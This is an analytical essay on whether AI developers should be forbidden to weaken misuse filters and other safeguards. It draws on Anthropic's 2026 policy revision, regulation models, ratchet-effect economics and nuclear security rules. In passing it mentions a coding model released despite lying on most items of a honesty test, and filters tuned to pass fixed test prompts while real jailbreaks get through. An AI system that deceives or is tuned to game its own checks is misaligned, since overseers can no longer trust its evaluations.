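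Several critics describe Anthropic's record as drift. Ruben Bloom recalls employees telling him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. When it later abandoned that idea, the safety policy became the reason not to worry, and then the company weakened the policy too. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter describes the 2026 revision as part of a wider trend of companies weakening their commitments as the profits at stake grow. Chris Painter of METR liked the new policy's emphasis on public reporting, but he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

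In 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to work out tests for its next safety level in advance, and the newsletter Obsolete questioned what a commitment meant if the company could revise it at any time. A spokesperson objected that the company had "a defined process" for changes, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. NASA also had a defined process, so Vaughan's history suggests that having one is only partly reassuring.

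But a ban on weaker replacements would not have saved *Challenger*. NASA kept the same basic design for the joint, but its engineers came to accept more damage to it. To catch that, a rule would have to cover standards as well as equipment. For an AI developer, those standards would include the number of successful jailbreaks that triggers a repair. Anthropic changed a standard of this sort in May 2025, when it decided to stop counting sophisticated insiders among the attackers it had to withstand.

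Rasmussen himself put more faith in showing people where the boundary of safe operation lies, and teaching them to work near it, than in adding a larger safety margin, because he expected people to adapt and use up the margin. A developer that has to keep its filter at 4% might likewise use up the margin by putting a more dangerous model behind the filter.

The evidence for drift also comes mostly from disasters. Investigators reconstruct the small steps that led to an explosion, but they rarely study organisations that relaxed a precaution ten times and were right each time. Accident research shows that drift can kill people, but not how often a small relaxation leads to harm.

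### Rivals who copy each other

Safeguards cost money and irritate customers, so how much a developer will spend on them depends partly on its rivals. If one company installs a cheaper filter and cuts its prices, the others lose business until they do the same. A weaker filter may also spread because the first company has made it look normal. On this view, the harm from a weaker filter includes its effect on other companies' filters, which the company making the change has no reason to take into account.

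*Responsible scaling policy v3* describes Anthropic's earlier hope for a "race to the top", in which its policy would encourage other companies to adopt similar ones. Mowshowitz accepts that the policy helped get OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop frameworks. If companies copy each other's improvements, they may well also copy a decision to weaken a safeguard.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gives some support to this fear. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and some of them now make their promises depend on what competitors do. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

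However, the order of events doesn't show who copied whom. OpenAI published its clause about less careful rivals in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge. The same commercial pressure could have influenced all four companies without any of them copying another.

Even if the race is real, it is a better argument for a common minimum than for a ratchet. Suppose one company's filter misses 4% of harmful requests and its rival's misses 20%. A ratchet that holds each company to its own best level would require the first to keep paying for its better filter but would let the second stay at 20%. The first would still be at a disadvantage, and it could no longer weaken its filter to catch up. A law that required both to stay below 5% would remove most of the disadvantage. Gallagher makes a related point when she writes that Anthropic's old policy failed because its requirements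 applied to Anthropic alone.

### A model of safety standards as commitments

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows mathematically how a common minimum can help the companies it restricts. In the paper's model, an upstream firm builds a general AI system and makes it safe to a certain level, and a downstream firm adapts the system for a particular use and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the firms share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both.

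In the simplest version, safety is a number, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

Both firms would earn more if each added 0.5 to the product's safety. Revenue would rise to 1, and each firm would receive 0.5, spend 0.25 and keep 0.25. But an agreement alone can't achieve this, because once the upstream firm has added its share, the downstream firm earns more by stopping at a total of 0.75. The downstream firm then keeps 0.3125, while the upstream firm keeps only 0.125, less than it earned without any agreement. Expecting this, the upstream firm never invests the extra amount. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the upstream firm and 1 in the finished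 product, the downstream firm can no longer stop short. Both firms then earn more, and the product is twice as safe.

This is another form of the commitment argument, in which the regulator holds companies to the commitment. Laufer and colleagues suggest that it may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation. It also fits how Anthropic and OpenAI have talked about slowing down. According to the Future of Life Institute, in mid-2026 both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

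A weak rule aimed only at the downstream firm can make the product less safe. Suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 that the firms would have reached anyway, and requires nothing of the upstream firm. Knowing that its partner must reach 0.49, alone if necessary, the upstream firm stops investing in safety, and its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. The downstream firm makes all the safety investment, stops at 0.49, and keeps almost no profit.

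The loss in this example is tiny, but the same equations can produce larger losses. With an equal split, any downstream minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.38 would lower it by almost a quarter. The general result holds however the firms divide the revenue, provided each gets some of it. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety, and found that rules could backfire or benefit both firms in those games too.

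An AI law would be risky if it made software suppliers to hospitals or banks keep their filters but did not cover the developer of the underlying model. The developer could then weaken its own protections and leave the suppliers to compensate.

The model gives mixed support to a ratchet rule. A minimum slightly below the level the firms would reach anyway can lower safety, while one at or above that level cannot. This favours a minimum that rises with industry practice over a fixed one that the industry has overtaken, at least if the rule covers only downstream firms. But the gains to both firms come from minimums above their current level, and a ratchet never raises safety by itself because it only preserves the safeguards developers have already chosen.

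The model also leaves out much of what makes the real question difficult. Its two firms are partners, so it can't show one competitor lowering its safety because another did. It also assumes that everyone knows exactly how safe the product is and that customers pay for safety. A misuse filter mainly protects people other than its buyers, who may care more about the harmless requests it blocks.

### People who acted on the promise

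The remaining argument is that weakening safeguards is unfair to people who made decisions based on them. Someone may take a job at a company because of its safety policy, a customer may build a product on its model, and a government may hold back from regulating it. If the company then weakens its safeguards, they can't easily reverse those decisions.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, made such a case to Anthropic after the February 2026 revision. He claimed that the company and its staff had presented the old commitments as firmer than they were. He said they had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to stricter regulation. He thought it plausible that the commitments had also helped attract investors, but he could not confirm it. In his view, the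 point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, accepted part of this. He wrote that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part. He agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but thought that talk of staying behind the frontier had mattered more. He disagreed about regulation because he believed the voluntary commitments had been meant to make binding ones more likely.

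Habryka relies mainly on an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic had evidently not read it. After the revision, Hubinger said he had only meant that the policy stated where the lines were, and had never claimed that the company would not move them. Mowshowitz sides with Habryka. He thinks that if Anthropic won't admit to breaking its commitments, its use of the word "commitment" was highly misleading.

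Anthropic reserved the right to revise the policy, and a careful reader would have known that. This weakens the claim that Anthropic broke a contract, but it is less of an answer to the claim that its employees encouraged people to ignore the reservation.

Reliance on a promise doesn't necessarily require the company to keep it forever, which is a more serious difficulty for supporters of a ban. Long notice would let employees leave, customers switch and legislators act. Thomas says that many staff could see early discussion of something like the new policy in January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it. A duty to announce such plans early would have helped the people Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it had to act on the old pledge. He adds that essentially none of the critics wanted the company to keep its old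 commitments for their own sake if that meant a pause that made no sense.

Notice that a safeguard is about to get worse helps less when the people at risk have no choice to make. Someone who might die in a biological attack can't switch to a different AI company's filter, and has probably never heard of the one that protects them. Their safety depends on how well the filter works.

### Which complaints are about safeguards in use

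Critics of the February 2026 revision objected to the loss of a promise. The Future of Life Institute likewise asks Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments" and Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" on such commitments. Its reviewers want each company to treat the promise to pause as a red line, whatever its competitors do. A rule against weaker filters would not restore that promise.

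The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, has collected a wider range of complaints. Gallagher sorts them into rules that companies evaded, ignored or changed:

- **OpenAI** released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classified it as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that its framework then required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
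- **Google** released a much stronger version of its Deep Think system the same month and at first pointed to safety tests of an older model. When the group asked again, the company said it had carried out additional tests.
- **xAI** published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
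- **Anthropic** is on the list for the thinner framework it wrote for California's law and for dropping the pledge to pause.

The complaint in the first three cases is that a company failed to apply a safeguard, test or limit it had promised. The complaint against Anthropic is that it kept its detailed promises legally unenforceable and then removed the most important one. A simple ratchet rule would have prevented none of these cases, because none shows a company replacing a working safeguard with a weaker one.

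Gallagher lists three gaps in the law: nothing stops companies from weakening their commitments, minimum standards are weak, and no one independently checks whether companies follow their frameworks. She wants independent experts to write the standards under government supervision, much as a private board writes accounting rules in the United States. Without such standards, a ratchet would also preserve frameworks that had little substance from the start.

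Two of the complaints in the Future of Life Institute's index more closely involve safeguards in use. The first concerns a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide, alleging that OpenAI removed safeguards from its chatbot over time. If it did, that is the kind of change a ratchet rule is meant to stop. The second concerns Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which all reversed earlier bans on military applications of their models between 2024 and 2026. A ratchet rule would have applied to those bans if it counted them as safeguards, because they were already in force. Supporters of the change could reply that military use is a political choice and that allowing it does not necessarily make the systems less safe.

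The shortage of clear examples may mean that developers rarely weaken safeguards already in use, or that outsiders rarely find out when they do. Anyone can compare a published policy with its previous version, but a change to a filter may leave no public trace. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public information and could not independently verify what companies told it.

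## The case for judging each change on its merits

People can favor judging each change on its merits without trusting developers any more than supporters of a ban do. They may doubt that anyone can predict which safeguards will still be worth keeping in two years. Holden Karnofsky made this argument from experience in February 2026. He had worked with METR on the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the drafting of the version of its responsible scaling policy that dropped the pledge to pause. In *Responsible scaling policy v3*, where he gives his own views and not the company's, he writes that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but he does not want every change to be hard.

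### What binding commitments did inside Anthropic

Karnofsky thinks a rigid commitment makes the wrong decision harder to take later if its drafters foresaw the future well, but makes the right decision harder if they didn't. The case for rigidity therefore depends on how sure the drafters are that they have picked the right commitment, and he now thinks picking the right one is harder than he believed in 2023.

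Karnofsky credits the old policy for the company's misuse filters. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Running the filters then required help from people across the company who had other priorities. Engineers had to build them into the production systems, someone had to decide which customers to exempt, and partners that offered the models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. He is still unsure that the result justified the effort, and asks whether strong protection on a few topics is better than moderate protection on many.

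Karnofsky had more doubts about security. To meet its standard against theft, the company focused on a few measures, mainly limits on how fast data can leave its network, which slow down anyone trying to copy a model's very large files. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it drew effort away from duller work that would have protected against many more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about the aim. Some thought it was to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company probably met without the data limits.

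Karnofsky worried most about the standards planned for more dangerous systems. Staff generally understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to be ready in time except to pause, perhaps for years, or to restrict the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same. Teams could try approaches that were unlikely to work and would probably waste resources, or they could make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement never applied.

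Karnofsky felt pressure on risk assessments because of the prospect of such a slowdown, and the evidence was rarely clear enough to offset that pressure. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its models was low. Nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic says that by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Karnofsky expects the company's reports to be more honest now that a finding of high risk no longer triggers a drastic penalty.

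He also warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable will follow its wording but ignore its purpose. A ratchet rule could easily lead to this behavior. Suppose the rule says that a new filter may not miss more than 4% of a fixed set of test prompts. Engineers adjust a cheap filter until it misses exactly 4% of them, but it still misses 9% of the requests real attackers send. The developer has complied with the rule, but more than twice as many harmful requests now get through.

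Karnofsky wants to get as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". He says he does not value business goals for their own sake, but he thinks demanding large sacrifices for small gains causes a backlash against safety work in general.

Much of this experience concerns promises about the future. The old policy set out what would make the risk low, but it was written without first asking whether anyone could do it. By contrast, a developer has already shown that it can run a safeguard that is in use. Karnofsky thinks specific lists of safeguards make the most sense where people understand fairly well what should be on them, and he says this is at least moderately true of the ASL-3 protections. His argument is therefore weaker against a rule that preserves existing filters than against the pledge to pause.

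His point about priorities still applies to filters already in use. Suppose a developer's filter for biological weapons misses 4% of harmful requests, and the developer has no filter for cyberattacks. Switching to a cheaper biological filter that misses 8% would save enough money to pay for a cyberattack filter that stops 70% of harmful requests. A ratchet rule that covers each filter separately would forbid the change. Someone judging it on the merits might allow it, but would first have to decide how many blocked cyberattack requests make up for one more missed request about a biological weapon.

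Most of this evidence comes from one person, Karnofsky, who works for the company and had pushed for the change for a year. A commenter under his post disputed the claim that his position had been consistent, noting that he once wrote a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Karnofsky accepts that he got things wrong. He says he always expected companies to revise their policies, but would have proposed a far less ambitious design had he known how much people would object to revisions. Either side can cite his change of mind. It suggests that even the people who devised the commitments could not write good ones, and also that a person's view of a constraint may change once they have to work under it.

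### Explaining a change instead of forbidding it

Karnofsky prefers milder kinds of pressure, and he saw one at Anthropic. After the company published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when staff discussed altering a filter or exempting a customer from it, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He liked that this discouraged changes that raised the risk but left the company free to drop a safeguard that no longer made sense. The current policy formally requires the company to report noteworthy changes.

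The other substitute is Anthropic's promise to try not to lower a public safety goal merely because it has missed the goal. Missing a goal has no automatic consequence, but Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and bad performance reviews to supply a good part of the pressure that the threat of a pause once did. He also thinks realistic goals motivate people better, just as a runner trying for a personal record will finish faster than one trying for the world record.

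These measures would probably not stop a company determined to weaken a safeguard. If a developer swaps a filter that misses 4% of 10,000 harmful requests a month for one that misses 8%, and the next report is six months away, an extra 2,400 get through before the public hears about the change. The developer then gives its reasons, and nobody outside has the power to reject them. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI make a similar complaint about the new arrangements as a whole, saying that Anthropic is in effect "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

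Anthropic's own leaders and board judged the February 2026 revision on its merits. The company explained the change in detail, and critics who found the explanation unconvincing could not block it. Someone who favours this approach will reply that a well-argued change is supposed to go through. Internal friction did slow the revision, which took a year after Karnofsky began to push for it in February 2025. He would like future revisions to meet some friction, though somewhat less than this one did.

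Karnofsky doesn't claim that his approach would restrain a company where nobody cares about safety. He says such policies work mostly through employees who take them seriously. He also hopes that outsiders will compare what companies publish and shame those whose reports are poor. He thinks nobody understands the risks well enough to write detailed rules that would improve an indifferent company without hampering a careful one. This is reasonable advice for a company that believes itself to be careful, but a legislator has to write one law for both careful and indifferent companies.

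Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and used its exception for less careful competitors. Williams and Freund think this would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the total risk, even if they added a lot. They preferred an open admission that the pledge would not hold. The same reasoning applies to a ban on weaker filters if the ban has an exception wide enough to use. A developer that wants a weaker filter will then put its effort into qualifying for the exception, and outsiders may learn less than they would from an open decision to weaken the filter.

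Lawmakers could make the duty to explain stricter without turning it into a ban. A law could require the developer to publish its reasons and its test results for both filters a month before the swap, except in emergencies. People could then object while the old filter was still running.

### Why rules that favour old risks can backfire

An older argument for weighing each case comes from product regulation. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, claimed that American safety law made life more dangerous by treating new risks more harshly than old ones. Huber based this claim on how agencies handled the burden of proof.

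Congress usually told an agency to set standards for old risks. The workplace safety agency, for instance, had to show that a chemical posed a significant risk before it could limit exposure, and it could not impose costs that threatened a whole industry. Congress usually required a licence for new risks. A company with a new food additive had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it was safe, and the agency could refuse just because it did not know enough. So if the evidence about two products was equally poor, the old one stayed on sale and the new one stayed off the market. The company also had to pay for the tests. Huber imagined a pesticide that would earn its maker $19 million but need $20 million of testing, so the maker would never apply for a licence, however safe the pesticide was.

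According to Huber, this matters more because most new products replace existing ones instead of simply adding to the risks people already face. The FDA banned a type of plastic bottle because small amounts of a carcinogenic material leached into the drink. The alternative was glass, and exploding glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year before plastic ones arrived. The FDA had no legal power to compare the two risks. It had also banned the sweetener cyclamate while saccharin remained legal, and Canada had done the reverse, so one of the two countries had kept the more dangerous sweetener. Huber thought legislators put up with this because manufacturers protest loudly when forced to change an old product, while people who would have benefited from a new one don't know what they have missed.

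A ratchet rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer favours old safeguards in the same way, even if the old filter was tested less than the new one must be. Testing costs also have the same effect as in the pesticide example. If a convincing comparison costs $3 million and the new filter would save $2 million, the developer keeps the old filter without finding out which is better.

Huber's remedy supports case-by-case judgment less than his complaint does. He wanted agencies to judge each new product's risk against the risk of whatever it would replace. People who want to forbid weaker replacements call for the same comparison. His argument therefore counts against a rule that favors the old safeguard whenever there is doubt, but it is compatible with a rule that requires replacements to be no worse.

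He was also confident that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace". He gave examples but did not count the cases in which the new product was worse. A filter that a developer chose because it is cheap may not be safer than the one it replaces.

Huber answered two objections to comparing risks. Some critics said that risks cannot be measured, and he replied that if so, nobody can regulate them rationally either. Others said that risks differ in kind, since people may fear cancer more than accidents, or rare catastrophes more than common hazards. He thought an agency that tried to respect all these differences would be unable to decide anything, which would leave the old risks in place. This second reply is less convincing for AI safeguards. A filter against biological weapons guards against a rare catastrophe and a filter against fraud against a common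 loss, so treating the two as interchangeable assumes most of what is in dispute.

Huber and Karnofsky would also disagree about the burden of proof. Karnofsky says that if governments wanted strict AI regulation, he would recommend something inspired by the FDA, in which developers choose their own methods but have to make a case that the risk is low. The FDA was Huber's main example of an agency that keeps safer products off the market. Karnofsky wants developers to be free to choose how they reduce risk, whereas Huber cared about which side loses when the evidence is unclear.

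### Why a developer might hide a better safeguard

Economists call it the "ratchet effect" when good results lead to harder targets. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called the practice of basing future targets on current performance almost universal in economic planning. A factory manager then has to weigh a bigger reward this year against a harder target next year. Van der Stede (2015), in *Target ratcheting*, describes a one-way version in company budgets, in which the target rises after a good year but does not fall after a bad one. A moving floor for safeguards is similar, since it rises when a developer improves a safeguard but does not fall afterwards.

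*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983 report; journal article 1985) models the manager's problem as a two-year game between a planner and a factory manager. Only the manager knows whether the factory is productive. The planner sets the terms of payment for the first year, sees how much the factory produces, and then sets new terms for the second.

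A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the manager might hold back. The planner pays 100 for each unit and deducts a fixed charge of 50. An unproductive factory does best by making one unit, which costs it 50, so it breaks even. A productive factory can make two units for 100 and earn 200 − 50 − 100 = 50. But the planner then knows it is productive and raises the charge to 100 the next year, so the factory earns nothing that year and 50 over the two years. If it instead makes only one unit in the first year, which costs it 25, it earns 25. The planner assumes it is unproductive and keeps the charge at 50, so in the second year it makes two units and earns 50. Hiding its ability raises its two-year total to 75, and the planner gets one unit fewer.

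A developer under a moving floor could face a similar choice. Suppose its engineers find a technique that would cut the share of harmful requests its filter misses from 4% to 1%. Once the developer uses it, 1% becomes the requirement, perhaps also for later models on which the technique costs far more to run. The developer might therefore leave the technique unused, or adjust it so that the filter misses 3%. It has less reason to hold back if the floor applies only to a single model that will be obsolete in a year, just as the factory's manager has no reason to hold back in the final year.

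In the model, the problem arises because the planner cannot promise to keep the terms unchanged. Freixas and colleagues considered this realistic. Laffont and Tirole (1988) agree, because contracts are costly to write and the future is hard to foresee, so somebody always keeps the discretion to use what others have revealed. A moving floor is unusual because the regulator does make a promise, but to raise the requirement. A regulator could instead promise not to raise it, or reward developers for the information. Freixas and colleagues found that the planner may do best by offering more generous terms in the first year, which gives the productive factory a reason to show what it can do. For AI, the reward might be quicker approval for a developer that reports a better safeguard.

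The evidence that people hold back is mixed. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found a substantial ratchet effect in an experiment on employers and workers, but competition in the labour market almost eliminated it. Competition among AI developers would not necessarily help, because a developer that has shown what it can do can't easily switch regulators as a worker might switch employers.

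*The Ratchet Effect*, a study based on nine annual surveys of managers between 2011 and 2019, casts more doubt. Managers' targets rose after good results, but the managers then found the new targets easier to meet, so good performance apparently did not make their lives harder. This pattern was stronger where the company could credibly make long-term commitments. The study suggests that a rising target does little damage if the ability to meet it rises faster. A developer whose filters become cheaper every year might be in that position, but one whose attackers improve faster than its filters would not.

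### A safeguard that may turn out to be useless

A ratchet rule can discourage a developer that has nothing to hide but is unsure whether a new safeguard will work. Suppose the safeguard costs 10 a year for five years. It has a 30% chance of being worth 25 a year to the developer, for instance by preventing costly incidents, and a 70% chance of being worth only 2. The developer learns the actual value after the first year. The table compares a developer that may then withdraw the safeguard with one that must keep it.

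| | Free to withdraw | Locked in |
|---|---|---|
| **Year one, on average** | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| **Years two to five if it works (30%)** | +60 | +60 |
| **Years two to five if it doesn't (70%)** | 0 | −32 |
| **Expected total** | +16.9 | −5.5 |

The first-year figure is the safeguard's average value, 7.5 + 1.4 = 8.9, minus its cost of 10. After that, a safeguard that works gains 15 a year, and one that doesn't loses 8 a year for as long as the developer has to run it. A developer that can withdraw the safeguard expects to gain 16.9, so it tries it. A developer that is locked in expects to lose 5.5, so it doesn't try it and gives up a 30% chance of a very good safeguard.

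A ratchet mainly discourages developers from trying safeguards that are unlikely to work. With the same costs and benefits, a developer that can withdraw a safeguard will try it if its chance of success is above about 10%, while a developer that is locked in needs about 35%. The rule therefore changes the decision only for safeguards between those two thresholds. It would do little to discourage proven techniques, and it would do the most harm in a young field where many ideas fail. Field evidence from other kinds of regulation also suggests that lock-in deters voluntary action.

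Supporters of a ban can object that the example counts only the safeguard's value to the developer. Suppose it also gives other people protection worth 12 a year, whether or not it pays off for the developer. The disappointing version is then worth 14 a year in total and costs 10, so society would be better off keeping it, but a developer that is free to withdraw it will do so. Over the five years, other people can expect protection worth 26.4 if the developer may withdraw the safeguard, and 60 if it must install and keep it. But if the law only forbids removal, the developer never installs the safeguard and other people get nothing. To secure the full 60, lawmakers have to require the developer to install the safeguard as well as keep it.

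### Trials and fixed floors

Much of the discouragement comes from the moving floor and would disappear under a fixed one. Suppose the law requires every developer to keep the protection it had at launch. A developer that adds an experimental safeguard can then remove it without falling below the floor. It expects to gain 16.9, the same as with no ratchet, and the original protection stays in place. The drawback is that the public has no guarantee of keeping any improvement, because the developer can also drop a safeguard that works if it later loses interest.

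An exempt trial period keeps more of the ratchet, because the developer may withdraw a new safeguard only during its first year, after which it counts towards the floor. In the example this again gives 16.9, because the developer knows by the end of the year whether the safeguard works, and one that works becomes permanent.

The trial has to last as long as it takes to get the answer. If the result takes two years but the trial ends after one, the developer must either give up or commit before it knows the result. It expects to lose money either way, so it never starts. Extending the trial to two years brings the expected gain back to 11.3. Anthropic has had trouble getting clear results about biological risk before the next model arrives, which suggests that a single fixed trial period would be too short for some safeguards and needlessly long for others.

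Neither solution addresses Karnofsky's worry about priorities. After keeping a filter for three years, a developer may find a better use for the money. By then any trial period has ended, and the developer may only just meet the floor, in which case it could not drop the filter.

### A ratchet that only loosens

A ratchet can also prevent rules from becoming stricter. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with a built-in security processor that enforces rules about what the chip may do, such as which models it may train. Governments would agree on the rules and update them. An appendix considers a version in which the rules could only become more permissive.

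This would be easy to arrange. Owners could install new rules on their chips but would never have to, so they would install an update only if it gave them more freedom. The advantage is that someone who buys a chip today would know that no future government could use an update to impose abusive conditions, such as making the chip report back on its owner. Supporters of the usual ratchet distrust developers and want to stop them from loosening safeguards, while this version is for people who distrust the rule makers and want to stop them from tightening safeguards.

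Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet that prevents restrictions from being added later would be a mistake in many cases. It would often be better to start with permissive rules and add restrictions when new evidence shows that a danger is real. If the original rules turned out to have a security flaw, such as failing to block something they were meant to block, nobody could make owners install a repair. It would also be impossible to add new methods of enforcement.

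They can imagine one situation in which it might make sense. A major incident convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous, but nobody knows how dangerous. The first rules forbid all computing jobs above a moderate size, and later updates permit particular kinds of work as people learn which kinds are safe. Even then, better algorithms may eventually let someone do dangerous things with jobs small enough to be allowed from the start, and governments could not lower the limit on chips already sold.

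## The case for allowing replacements that pass an equivalence test

Someone can want a developer to maintain the level of protection it has reached without caring which safeguards provide it. Under an equivalence test, the developer can choose its own safeguards and needs outside approval or a listed exception only if a replacement is weaker.

This middle position keeps the commitment that supporters of a ban want, because a developer can't go below the old safeguard's level of effectiveness just because the old filter has become expensive. It also relies on the comparison between old and new safeguards that Huber wanted regulators to make. But someone has to be able to make that comparison, and someone else to check it. American and British regulators have used tests of this kind for decades in nuclear plants and other workplaces.

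### Security plans at nuclear plants

Every American nuclear power plant has a written security plan covering its guards, barriers, alarms and patrols. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(p), lets the owner change the plan without permission if the change does not decrease the plan's effectiveness. The owner must keep a record of the change and report it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within two months. If the change would decrease effectiveness, the owner must apply for a licence amendment and wait for approval. The NRC's rule for sites that store spent fuel, *Change to physical security and safeguards contingency plans*, makes the same distinction.

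Owners were unsure what counted as a decrease, so NRC (1995) sent them a letter explaining the test, which it replaced with a revised version in 2014. The letter included a form. The owner writes down the old commitment, the new one and anything that offsets the loss. It then considers whether the change would delete or contradict a regulatory requirement, and whether it would lower the overall performance of the security system against the "design basis threat", which is the kind of attack that the plant must be able to withstand. If the answer to both is no, and the written reasons support it, the owner can go ahead. (A further question covers plants that already have approved alternatives to the standard measures.)

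The form also directs the owner to consider why the commitment was in the plan and whether it made up for something else. An AI developer could easily forget to do this. Suppose it lets a research partner use looser filters and vets the partner's staff more closely to compensate. Two years later, a new team finds the vetting slow and sees no sign that it has ever caught anyone. If the team drops the vetting without knowing why it began, the looser filters remain with nothing to make up for them.

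In one of the letter's ten examples of acceptable changes, a plan requires two armed officers whenever a vehicle gate opens. The owner may cut this to one if staff in an alarm station watch the gate by camera. The NRC reasoned that the camera deters attackers about as well as the second officer, and that those staff are in the best position to send help. In another, the owner cuts patrols to two per eight-hour shift. The NRC relied partly on earlier guidance that one patrol every four hours was enough.

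The NRC used different baselines in these two examples. It compared the new gate arrangement with the old one and judged them about equal, but it compared the new patrol arrangement mainly with the required minimum. The letter supports both baselines. It says that the plan's overall effectiveness must not fall, but it also lets owners reduce commitments that "have exceeded regulatory requirements". The NRC's inspection manual is closer to the second baseline. Under the manual, a change is not a decrease in effectiveness if the plant complies with the regulations, accounts for site conditions, and can still detect, assess, intercept and stop the attackers in the design basis threat.

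A rule that seems to hold developers to their current performance can therefore hold them only to a fixed minimum. If an AI law used the same words, a developer whose filter missed 1% of harmful requests might argue that a replacement that missed 4% was still adequate against the attackers it had to plan for. To preserve the 1% rate, lawmakers would have to specify that replacements are compared with the current safeguard's actual performance, even where that exceeds the requirement.

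The NRC also judges the whole plan, so an improvement in one area may offset a reduction in another. This lets owners spend money where it does the most good, but it also makes the comparison harder to check, because it is hard to say how many cameras would replace the protection a guard provides. The letter's justification for the gate is a professional judgment unsupported by test results.

The comparison with AI holds best for procedure, since a developer could fill in much the same form before changing a filter. But the form depends on an agreed description of the attacker, and there isn't one for AI yet. A regulator might specify someone with basic technical training, two weeks to spare and access to every published jailbreak. It would have to update that description often as new jailbreaks were published.

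### Changes that raise the risk only slightly

A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.59, covers changes to a plant's equipment and operating procedures. The engineer first checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. If it would, or if the answer to any of eight further questions is yes, the owner needs to apply for a licence amendment.

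Four of the questions are about whether the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident that the plant's safety report already covers, the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction, or the consequences of either. Two more are about whether it could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The last two are about whether it would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and whether it departs from the method of calculation used in the safety report.

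Before 1999, a nuclear plant owner needed approval for any change that might increase the probability of an accident, however slightly. The NRC then raised the threshold to a "more than minimal" increase, which works as a non-inferiority margin. This spares owners from seeking permission for trivial changes, but safety can drift downward because owners update the safety report as they make changes, so the next change is compared with a slightly worse baseline.

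Suppose an AI regulator adopted the same rule and treated a 10% increase in misses as minimal. A developer whose filter misses 4% of harmful requests could move to 4.4%, then to 4.84%, and after seven such changes the filter would miss about 7.8%. The developer would have needed approval to go from 4% to 8% in one step. In a nuclear plant, other regulatory limits would eventually stop these increases from accumulating. An AI rule could prevent this more directly by comparing every change with the last level that an outsider approved, so that the total increase since then could not exceed 10%.

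The questions about new dangers would be useful for AI filters, because two filters can each miss 4% of requests but fail in very different ways. The old filter's misses might be scattered, so an attacker has to find a new trick each time. The new filter's misses might all come from a single trick that works on every topic and anyone can copy from a forum. A test based on the percentage would score them equally. Under a rule like 50.59, the new kind of failure would be enough to require approval for the change.

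### How the NRC is revising these rules

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. On July 1, 2026, the agency proposed a package of 17 measures, by Power Magazine's count. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the package "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" to speed up the safe deployment of new reactors.

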